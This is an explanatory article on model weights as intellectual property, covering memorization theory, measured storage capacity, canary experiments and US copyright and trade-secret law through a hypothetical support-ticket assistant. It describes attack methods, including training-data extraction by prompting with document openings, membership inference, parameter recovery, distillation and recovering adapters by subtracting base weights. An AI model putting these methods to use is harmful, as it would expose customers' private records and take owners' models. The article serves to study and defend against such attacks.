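# Model weights as encoded intellectual property: extraction, inversion and replication attacks on trained models

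## What model weights are and who loses what when they leak

The weights of an AI model, also called its parameters, are the numbers that determine what the model computes. A modern model has billions of them, and no person chooses them individually. A training program starts from random values, adjusts them in small steps using a very large collection of examples, and saves the result in a file. Anyone who obtains the file can run the model and may be able to recover pieces of the examples. Some of this is possible even for people who can only send questions to the model.

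A model's code sets its general structure, but its weights hold the patterns learned from the training data. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) observes that, for this reason, the weights are the part that developers are most likely to treat as proprietary and that copyright owners are most likely to scrutinise. Both groups have a stake in the weights, and measures that protect one group can harm the other.

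### From text to probabilities

A language model does not operate on words directly. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model takes the sequence so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

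$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The system then picks either the most likely token or a random one from among the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example that the U.S. Copyright Office takes from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, a model given "Twinkle twinkle" will most likely continue with "little star".

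A service can return only the chosen text, or it can also return probabilities or logits. A list of scores gives an attacker far more information than a single word does.

### How training leaves a trace

In the first and largest round of training, the model receives the tokens so far at each position in a document, and the correct output is the next token. For a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few", and so on to the end of the passage.

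The quantity that training reduces is the loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$. The factor $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

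Suppose only three tokens were possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The next token in the training text is the second one. The slope of the loss for each logit is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 for the correct token, which gives 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. A step of size 1 against that slope moves the logits to about 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, and raises the correct token's probability from 24% to 55%. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the logits, usually in much smaller steps, but it pushes the logits in the same direction.

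Training treats a rule of grammar and a telephone number the same way, because learning either one lowers the loss. Millions of documents push the weights toward the rule of grammar, while only the documents that contain the telephone number push them toward it, and later steps may undo that push. If the number recurs, or if training goes over the same document many times, the pushes add up. In their legal essay *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe the patterns in a model as ranging from the very abstract to the very specific, where the pattern is the training text itself.

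Whether anyone can recover the text depends on how much probability the model gives each correct token. If it gives every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 99%, a random draw reproduces the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 50% per token, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. A system that always picks the most likely token will output the passage every time if the correct token is the most likely one at every step.

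When a one-sentence prompt yields several hundred words of such text, the words came from the weights, unless they are so predictable that any competent model would produce them or the system looked them up somewhere. The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked the idea that such text is "in" a model, writing that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert the length into binary and then into English, you can find today's *New York Times* on it. But a measurement precise enough to yield the article has to contain the article already, so the toothpick contributes nothing. The prompt is different because it doesn't contain the words that follow it.

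Memorization generally means that a model's weights hold information about specific training examples that someone can recover. Cooper and Grimmelmann use a narrower definition for lawyers, in which a model has memorized a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They also insist that memorization happens during training and that the output revealing it is a symptom.

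*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects several ways of measuring memorization. Text is "discoverably" memorized if the model, given the true beginning of a training document, continues it exactly. It is "extractable" if someone without the training data can construct a prompt that produces it. The owner of a document can use a discoverability test to check whether the model has memorized it, but only extractability describes what an outsider could obtain. "Counterfactual" memorization compares models trained with and without an example, to distinguish the example's effect from what the model would have produced anyway.

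### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

Pretraining is the first, very large round of training, which gives a model its general command of language. Fine-tuning is later training of the same model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The distinction is loose because, as the U.S. Copyright Office points out, training can stop at any point and resume with different data under a different company. For example, after Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. One file of weights can therefore carry traces of data from several owners who have never dealt with each other.

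Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation instead, a method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Where the original model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted model computes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

in which $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than $k$ or $d$. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

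The two small matrices make up a LoRA adapter. Developers often share adapters as separate files, and by 2023, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had created hundreds of thousands of them. In the usual set-up, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter's whole effect on the model comes from fine-tuning. A developer can also merge the adapter into the main weights, but if the original model is public, anyone who has the merged weights can subtract the original ones to recover $BA$.

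### The support-ticket example

A hypothetical firm sells accounting software and has ten years of confidential support tickets, which contain customers' names, account details, descriptions of problems, and the fixes its engineers worked out. The firm downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), fine-tunes it on the tickets, and sells access to the resulting support assistant over the internet. It keeps the tuned weights private.

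Many real assistants also search a database while they answer, and a ticket leaked from that database may never have been in the weights. This example therefore assumes that the assistant has no database to search.

Open-weight licences typically allow the firm to download, modify and deploy a model, but Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that they may also limit commercial use or volume, require branding, or forbid using the model or its outputs to build a competing one. Occasionally a licence requires derivatives to be released on the same open terms. A firm that missed such a clause could be obliged to publish weights it meant to keep secret.

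The firm's customers have black-box access, which means they can only send queries and read answers. The firm has white-box access, which means it holds the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines "white-box" more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data. In that taxonomy, the cases in between are "gray-box", such as an attacker who knows the weights but not the data. The simpler division is more useful for attacks that aim to discover the training data.

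Someone with the weights can calculate the exact probability of any text, compute gradients through the model, and run as many trials as their hardware allows. A customer of the assistant has to work through any query limits, prompt filters and answer filters the firm has put in place. If a customer tries and fails to extract a ticket, that is weak evidence that the weights don't contain it, because a filter may have blocked it.

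### Three ways to rob the firm

An attacker who wants the tickets themselves tries training-data extraction, which means making the model output its training text word for word or nearly so. The attacker might prompt the model with the way the firm's tickets usually begin and, if it works, the model will continue with a real customer's complaint.

Model inversion reconstructs training inputs, or features of them, from a model's outputs, its weights or differences between weights. Vassilev and colleagues describe the classic form, in which attacks on classifiers reconstruct a typical member of a class that is similar in meaning to the training examples but not a copy of any of them. An attacker could learn, for example, that many of the firm's tickets concern failed tax filings by mid-sized hospitals, without recovering any single ticket. Other inversion methods target individual records.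 Their results may look like those of extraction, so the distinction between the two depends on the method used.

Membership inference only determines whether a given example was in the training set, so the attacker must already have the example or a guess at it. Confirmation can still do damage if, for instance, the example is a ticket reporting a security breach at a named hospital. Attackers also use membership inference in extraction, to separate real training text in a model's outputs from plausible text the model made up.

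Replication copies the product rather than the tickets. A competitor might calculate some or all of the weights from the assistant's answers, which is called parameter recovery. It might instead train its own model on the assistant's answers to a large number of questions. This is called distillation, and it is routine and legitimate when developers use it on their own models. Or someone might steal the weights file. Security researchers, including Vassilev and colleagues, often call copying a model through queries "model extraction", which is easy to confuse with the extraction of training data.

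| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker takes | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Black-box can suffice; white-box gives more scope | Actual tickets, or long passages of them | Customers named in the tickets; the firm, as keeper of the tickets |
| Model inversion | Black-box, preferably with scores, or white-box; some methods compare tuned and original weights | What the tickets were like; sometimes individual records | Customers; the firm |
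| Membership inference | Black-box, preferably with scores, or white-box; also a candidate ticket | Confirmation that a ticket was in the training set | The customer concerned |
| Parameter recovery | Black-box, preferably with logits or probabilities | Some or all of the weights | The firm, as owner of the model |
| Distillation | Black-box, with many queries | The assistant's abilities, in a different set of weights | The firm, as owner of the model |
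| Theft of the file | A break-in or an insider | The complete model | The firm, and then everyone whose data is in the weights |

The last row shows how one kind of loss can lead to another. Whoever steals the file has white-box access from then on and can attack the training data at leisure, without any filter. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that copying weights through queries is often a step towards further attacks.

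### Two owners, two kinds of law

In the example, the firm owns the model and also holds the tickets, which makes its position look simpler than it is. The customers have an interest in what they wrote. So do the people who wrote the books and articles in the original pretraining data, and they have no contract with the firm. The developer of the open model also has a claim, though some licences limit it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reproduces Meta's terms for Llama 3, under which the licensee owns the modifications it makes.

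These interests conflict when a customer suspects that the assistant contains its tickets. The customer can find out only by trying to extract them, which looks like an attack to the firm. For example, when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, it offered as evidence of copying long passages that ChatGPT had produced when prompted with the openings of its articles. OpenAI called the prompting misuse.

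Copyright protects the expression in a work, such as its wording, but not the facts or ideas behind it. In the United States, the copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute, publicly perform or display the work, and to prepare works derived from it. These rights do not depend on secrecy, so a published novel has the same protection as an unpublished one. A customer will normally hold the copyright in the wording of its own complaint, if it is original enough, and the firm will normally hold the copyright in its engineers' replies. Extraction copies that wording. An inversion attack that yields only the gist of the tickets may copy nothing that copyright covers, even if it reveals a great deal. Courts have begun to decide whether the weights themselves count as a copy of the text inside them.

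The firm's copyright in its weights is doubtful. Henderson and Lemley argue that American law probably gives none in most cases, because no human author sets the individual numbers and because copyright excludes methods of operation. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is also a string of unreadable numbers, but they distinguish it because a compiler translates code that a person wrote, while weights are not a translation of human-written text. Their argument about authorship is strong, though a developer who can point to creative choices in selecting the data may still have a claim.

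That leaves trade-secret law, which practitioners already rely on. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, assigns code to copyright and assigns weights, datasets and prompts to trade secrecy. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for its trade-secret chapter sets out the federal test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must draw economic value from being neither generally known nor readily ascertainable by proper means. The test covers facts as well as wording, however they are stored, so the engineers' fixes could be trade secrets on paper, in a database or in a matrix.

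Secrecy is therefore a condition of the right. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual-property agency, notes that information generally loses protection, or never gains it, when a company takes no reasonable precautions and discloses it without a confidentiality agreement. If the firm's assistant gives an engineer's fix to any customer who asks an ordinary question, a rival can argue that the fix was readily ascertainable, or that the firm was careless to train on it. If someone posts the tuned weights online and they spread, the firm may no longer have a secret to protect, though it may still sue the person who took them.

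Under trade secret law, it also matters how the weights were taken. The U.S. Code lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy among "improper means", and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Copying the file from the firm's server is theft on any reading. A competitor that pays for access and trains its own model on the answers can argue that it only studied a product it had bought. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* treats it as unsettled whether what distillation takes can be a trade secret and whether taking it can be misappropriation.

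A firm can forbid distillation in its terms of use, and most providers have similar terms. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such terms would be enforceable without an underlying intellectual-property right. As of 2025, they knew of account suspensions but of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms.

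## Theory and capacity measurements: how much data weights can hold

Gradient descent can store a rare telephone number in a model's weights. Theorists have proved that, for certain simplified problems, a model that stores individual examples is more accurate than one that learns only general patterns. Other researchers have measured how many bits of training data a model of a given size can hold. This capacity limits how much of a large dataset could be in the model's weights.

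### Why accuracy can depend on storing rare examples

The argument for storing examples goes back to Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which studies classifiers, models that assign a label to each input. It treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of a particular bird species from a particular angle. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare (the "long tail"), so any training set will contain some of them exactly once. If nothing else in the data indicates the right label for one of these "singletons", the model can get it right only by storing the label.

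The value of storing a label depends on how often its subpopulation will come up again. In a dataset of $n$ examples, a subpopulation that appears once may have a true frequency of about $1/n$, in which case storing its label improves the model's answers for every later member. It may also be an outlier that will practically never recur, in which case the stored label is useless. The training algorithm can't distinguish the two cases from one example, so the most accurate policy is to store the label in both.

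Suppose one ticket in the accounting firm's archive reports that the software rejects a certain Portuguese tax form. It could be the first of hundreds of such reports or the only one. An assistant must learn the fix in either case to achieve the lowest possible error.

Feldman's measure of label memorization is a counterfactual one:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

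Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $S$ the dataset, $S^{\setminus i}$ the dataset without example $i$, and $h$ the resulting model. A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because the example was in its training data. The main theorem then gives the price of not fitting singletons:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the model gets wrong}]$$

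The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, then

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Feldman calculates this for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the model gets wrong adds at least $0.47/n$ to its error. Getting all of them wrong would therefore add about 8 percentage points. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the added error to about 7 points. The lowest possible error, to which this is added, is about 15%.

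The proof assumes that the algorithm isn't given in advance which subpopulations are common, and that a singleton's label can't be predicted from the other data. It also assumes that a model that labels one member of a subpopulation correctly tends to label the others correctly. If few subpopulations have frequencies near $1/n$, then $\tau_1$ is negligible and ignoring singletons adds almost no error.

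Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang provide some support. They identified memorized examples in standard image datasets and found that removing them from the training data made the models significantly less accurate. But the theory and the experiments both concern labels, and a model can store a ticket's label without storing the ticket itself.

### Why irrelevant details can end up in the weights

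Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the argument to the whole content of an example. In one of their problems, each example is a string of $d$ binary features and belongs to a cluster. A few features have fixed values throughout the cluster, and the rest are uniformly random. The model must identify a new example's cluster. The fixed features are recognizable when there are many examples from a cluster, because they never change, but a single example doesn't show which features are fixed. A near-optimal model therefore has to keep a large share of that example's string, including random features.

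The first ticket about a new software fault might mention an error code, an operating system, a customer's name and an invoice number. Perhaps only the error code will help with the next report of the same fault, but one ticket isn't enough to show that.

Another of their problems resembles language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own hidden string of $d$ random bits. A training example shows the beginning of the string, up to a random point, and the model must predict the next bit after some other beginning. In the version without noise, a model that has seen one example and comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible error must store at least

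$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - h(2\epsilon)\bigr)$$

bits about it, where $h$ is the binary entropy function and $(d+1)/2$ is the example's average length. For a string of 1,000 bits and an $\epsilon$ of one percentage point, that is about 430 of the 500 bits the example contains on average.

Their general theorem shows that, for a dataset $X$ of $n$ examples of $d$ bits each, any sufficiently accurate training method must produce a model $M$ for which $I(X; M \mid P) = \Omega(nd)$. The left side measures how much $M$ reveals about $X$ to someone who already knows the true distribution $P$, so it counts only information specific to the sample. This amount is at least a constant fraction of the dataset's $nd$ bits.

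The theorem requires many singletons. If there are as many equally common subpopulations as examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. With enough additional data there are none, and a far smaller model is then enough for some of the problems. The proof also assumes that data about one subpopulation reveals nothing about another, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification for language. For example, a ticket about a tax form shares its grammar, vocabulary and much of its subject with thousands of others. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, describes it as unclear how far such results carry over to more typical datasets.

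The theorem also doesn't supply an attack, since the weights could contain the information in a form that nobody can practically read out. Brown and colleagues tried simple black-box attacks on small classifiers trained on synthetic data from the clustering problem, and recovered on average more than 97% of the singletons' bits, but this data was built to match the theory. For real data, the theory mainly gives reason to worry about unusual records and explains why defences such as differential privacy may reduce accuracy on them.

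### Counting the stored bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much language models store by treating them as compression programs. A compressor that uses a model's predictions can encode a text $x$ in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, called its codelength, where $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives the text. A text with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. Training shortens the codelength of the training text, but when that text is ordinary English, it is hard to tell whether the model has stored the passage or has just become better at predicting English.

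Random text removes the ambiguity. Morris and colleagues built sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then carries $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits of information and a sequence carries 704, and no knowledge of general patterns can shorten that. If a trained model can encode one of the sequences in 200 bits, the other 504 must be in its weights. For $N$ sequences of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $V$, the total is

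$$\text{stored bits} = N S \log_2 V - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(-\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)\bigr)$$

Morris and colleagues studied hundreds of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They tested membership inference on models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but measured capacity on much smaller ones, with 100,000 to 20 million. They trained each of these smaller models for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits rose to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

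Models with 16-bit weights stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter, averaging 3.51. With 32-bit weights the average was 3.83, so doubling the file size increased measured capacity by only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to use the weights.

### What happens once a model is full

A model with a million parameters can store about 3.6 million bits, enough for 5,100 of the random sequences. If it trains on ten times as many sequences, it still stores about 3.6 million bits, an average of about 70 of the 704 bits in each sequence.

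Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated web text. They measured memorization by how many fewer bits each model needed to encode a passage than a larger reference model trained on much more data. Memorization rose with the size of the dataset until the model was roughly at capacity, and then fell. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. This may be because a model without room to store examples separately has to rely on what they have in common.

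On their largest text datasets, the models completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so the remaining successes were due to predictable text and not to memorization. Membership inference also became harder. Morris and colleagues tested a simple attack, which guesses that a text was in the training data if the model gives it a low loss. They derived a formula for the attack's success from small models and checked it on models of 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, where most predictions were close. For models with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, as contemporary language models have, the formula predicts that the attack does no better than chance on the average example.

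Some passages are memorized far more than the average. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity on mostly English text, the most memorized passages were typically those with the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one entire Japanese sequence from a single token. There were no duplicates, so repetition doesn't explain this. Feldman's account fits better, because even a lot of English text is little help in predicting a Japanese sentence.

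### Why other experiments give other figures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated capacity at about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as a person's birthday, university and employer, and varied the wording each time in their main experiments. They counted only the information in the facts, while Morris and colleagues counted every token. A model that has stored a birthday may be unable to reproduce any sentence that mentioned it, so the 2-bit figure measures stored facts, which are closer to trade secrets than to copyrighted text.

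Their figure also depends on repetition. The models reached 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues saw a similar shortfall with their largest random dataset, which had 8 million sequences. Training works out at about 250 passes over that dataset, and the model they examined closely stored only a little over half as much from it as from smaller ones.

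Irrelevant data also reduced capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the models' capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text limited the drop to a factor of two. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

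Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the method of Morris and colleagues and got 0.785. Their models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and had to learn only one random label for each four-token input. Song and Ye trained them with strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Developers use both techniques to discourage memorization, so a lower figure is unsurprising.

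Measured capacity per parameter can vary greatly depending on which parameters are counted. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. For their larger datasets, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. But in the largest experiment, 99% of the parameters were in the embedding table, which assigns a list of numbers to each token. Leaving the table out, as researchers often do when they report a model's size, raises the figure to about 152 bits per parameter. A 32-bit parameter cannot hold 152 bits, so much of the information about the facts must have been in the table.

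There is no theoretical reason to expect a universal constant. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer can memorize $N$ labels with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters if the inputs are sufficiently distinct. But each parameter must then store many bits. A million random yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so a thousand parameters would have to hold about a thousand bits each, far more than the weights of real models have.

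The 3.6-bit figure is therefore best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Applying it to a model with 70 billion parameters also means extrapolating by a factor of 3,500 from models with at most 20 million. Some evidence from full-sized models suggests that storage keeps growing with size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions of varying obscurity and found that the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models answered no more questions correctly than older models of the same size, although they were much better at reasoning.

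### Seventy billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits each, 70 billion parameters can hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give 15 trillion tokens as the amount of training data for a recent model. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{252 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{15 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.017\ \text{bits per token}$$

The space needed to store a token depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose the average token contains 2 bits of information that a model can't predict even after it has learned the language. Storing all the training text would then take 30 trillion bits, about 120 times the model's capacity. Reasonable changes to either figure wouldn't close that gap, so the model can't contain all its training data word for word.

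The model could still contain a great deal of its training text. At the same assumed 2 bits per token, a novel of 130,000 tokens would need 260,000 bits (32.5 kilobytes). One percent of the model's capacity would hold about 9,700 such novels, which would make up less than a hundredth of one percent of the training text. An average of 0.017 bits per token is consistent with a model that stores those novels whole and almost nothing of most other documents. The average therefore doesn't show whether a particular book is in the weights. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) cite extraction experiments that have recovered text from some books but not others.

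In practice the space for such material is probably smaller, though even a hundredth of the capacity could hold many novels. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude below the parameter count, because general knowledge takes up much of the space and training methods limit pure memorization.

What a model stores depends on how unusual a text is and how often it appears, and the texts most at risk are both hard to predict and often repeated. General patterns do little to predict an unusual passage, so the model has to store more of it to predict it well, but if the passage occurs only once in 15 trillion tokens, later training may erase it. Li's results show this effect on obscure facts. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist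 with 10 to 50 citations.

Fine-tuning can make private documents fit that description. If the accounting firm has 100,000 tickets of 300 tokens each, then at 2 bits per token they contain 60 million bits. That is about 0.25% of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters, and the firm may train on the tickets several times. A small adapter might not have room for all of them. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of about 2 bits per adapter parameter for one model. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about a third of the tickets.

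## Experiments with planted data: what fine-tuning leaves in the weights

A model's capacity sets an upper limit on how much fine-tuning can leave in it. To find out what fine-tuning does leave, researchers plant artificial secrets, called canaries, in the training data and look for them in the finished model.

### Ranking a planted secret

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then used the model to score the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted sentence was the most likely, and the second most likely differed from it in one digit.

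Their measure of how well a model has memorized a canary is its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of candidate secrets, and the rank is the true secret's position when the model orders the candidates from most to least likely.

Suppose the accounting firm plants a ticket containing an invented four-digit PIN. A model that has never seen the ticket could rank the PIN anywhere among the 10,000 candidates, so the PIN's typical rank is about 5,000 and its exposure about 1. If fine-tuning moves the PIN up to rank 100, its exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 100$, or about 6.6, and an attacker who tries PINs in the model's order succeeds on the hundredth guess. Rank 1 gives the maximum exposure, $\log_2 10{,}000$, which is about 13.3.

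Even a canary with rank 1 may not appear when someone types the beginning of the sentence. In the nine-digit experiment, the model's most likely first digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote a search program that explores the most probable partial numbers first. It found a planted nine-digit number with about 100,000 queries, compared with the billion needed to try every number.

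When a model fine-tuned on real customer tickets leaks a detail, it is often unclear where the detail came from. A customer's address might also be on a website in the pretraining data, and a plausible invoice number might be a lucky guess. If the model instead outputs a canary, a long random string planted in the fine-tuning data, that data is the only likely source. The researcher also controls how often and when the canary appears in training, and can train the same model without it for comparison. A failed search for real secrets is harder to interpret, because the researcher may not have known what to look for.

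Because canaries are artificial, Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets. They trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of the energy company Enron and recovered three of the ten credit-card and social security numbers they tested. The amount of other training data matters a great deal. In Google's Smart Compose, which suggests words to people writing emails, a canary planted 10,000 times among a billion word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction. A firm that fine-tunes on its own archive is closer to the Enron case.

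### Why some canaries leave no trace

Repetition generally raises exposure, but it isn't enough by itself. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to classify about 10,000 queries from bank customers, a task close to the accounting firm's. They added 64 canaries, in which the correct answer also contained a customer's name and a four-digit reference number. The query included the number in some runs and had "[redacted]" in its place in others.

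The median canary reached the maximum exposure after 16 appearances when the query hid the number, but median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the query showed it. In the second case, the model had learned to copy the number from the query, and when the researchers substituted a different number, it copied that one every time. Because copying already gives the correct tokens a high probability, storing them would do little to reduce the training loss.

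This suggests that an account number is at less risk if the customer's message contains it and the engineer's reply repeats it. The fix, or an internal case number that appears only in the reply, is more likely to end up in the weights. This difference depends on computing the loss only on the answers, as in this set-up. If the firm also trains its model to predict the customers' messages, the account numbers in them become training targets too.

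Timing also had a large effect. With a constant learning rate (step size), moving eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last raised median exposure from 3.7 to the maximum. With a learning rate that shrank during training, the same move lowered it from 8.8 to 1.3, presumably because the late steps were too small to store much.

A canary's exposure also depended on how often the other canaries appeared. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries appeared four times, but reached the maximum when others appeared more often. Perhaps the model learned from the frequent canaries to produce this kind of answer from memory. A firm that plants a few canaries and finds no sign of them in the model therefore can't assume that the result holds for other arrangements of its data.

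### How much an adapter can hold

Many firms train only a LoRA adapter. Tan, Du and Feng applied the random-sequence method of Morris and colleagues to these adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, the source of the 2-bit figure. They attached adapters of different shapes to a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters and trained them for up to 256,000 steps. An adapter's rank $r$ sets the width of its two matrices.

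| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter on MLP layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-3 adapter on all layers | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter on all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |

A transformer has attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. With about the same number of parameters, adapters on MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open-weight model with half a billion parameters, MLP adapters stored more than four times as much, although the attention adapter was sensitive to the learning rate. This may be because, as Tan and colleagues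 point out, an MLP adapter changes the model's internal state at a position directly, while an attention adapter can only act through averages over earlier positions.

The capacity to store random data comes from the adapter, and pretraining the frozen model adds none. An adapter on a model with random, untrained weights at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's logits were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%, however the adapter changed the internal state. Adding one trainable number that multiplied the logits raised the figure to 3.23 bits, more than an adapter stored on a pretrained model.

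Tan and colleagues also trained a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible kind, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It had 1.15 million parameters and stored 98% of the information in 1,600 random sequences, 94% in 3,200 and 51% in 6,400. The last figure works out at 2.0 bits per parameter:

$$1.15 \times 10^6 \times 2.0 \approx 2.3 \times 10^6\ \text{bits} \approx 290\ \text{kB}$$

The amount was still rising when training stopped, so the true capacity is probably higher.

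For the accounting firm, 2.3 million bits would hold about 3,800 of its 100,000 tickets, at 600 bits each, or about 87,000 eight-digit account numbers. Larger adapters are common. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 80 million bits, which is more than the roughly 60 million in the firm's whole archive. If the firm sends such an adapter to a contractor, it can't assume that the file is too small to contain the tickets.

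### Why supervised training stores secrets and GRPO does not

An adapter that learns a useful task won't use all its capacity for storage. To measure how much it does store, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on questions about invented personnel records. Most of the questions came with the answer in the prompt, but the answers to planted questions, such as "What is the code of user80400?", appeared only as training targets.

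Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the given answers, stored 92% of the information contained in two-digit secrets and 60% for eight-digit secrets. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, stored none.

Supervised training raises the probability of the correct answer, however low it was to begin with. GRPO never shows the model the correct answer. Instead, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In this experiment, right answers scored 1 and wrong ones 0, so if every answer to a prompt was wrong, the scores gave no information about the right one.

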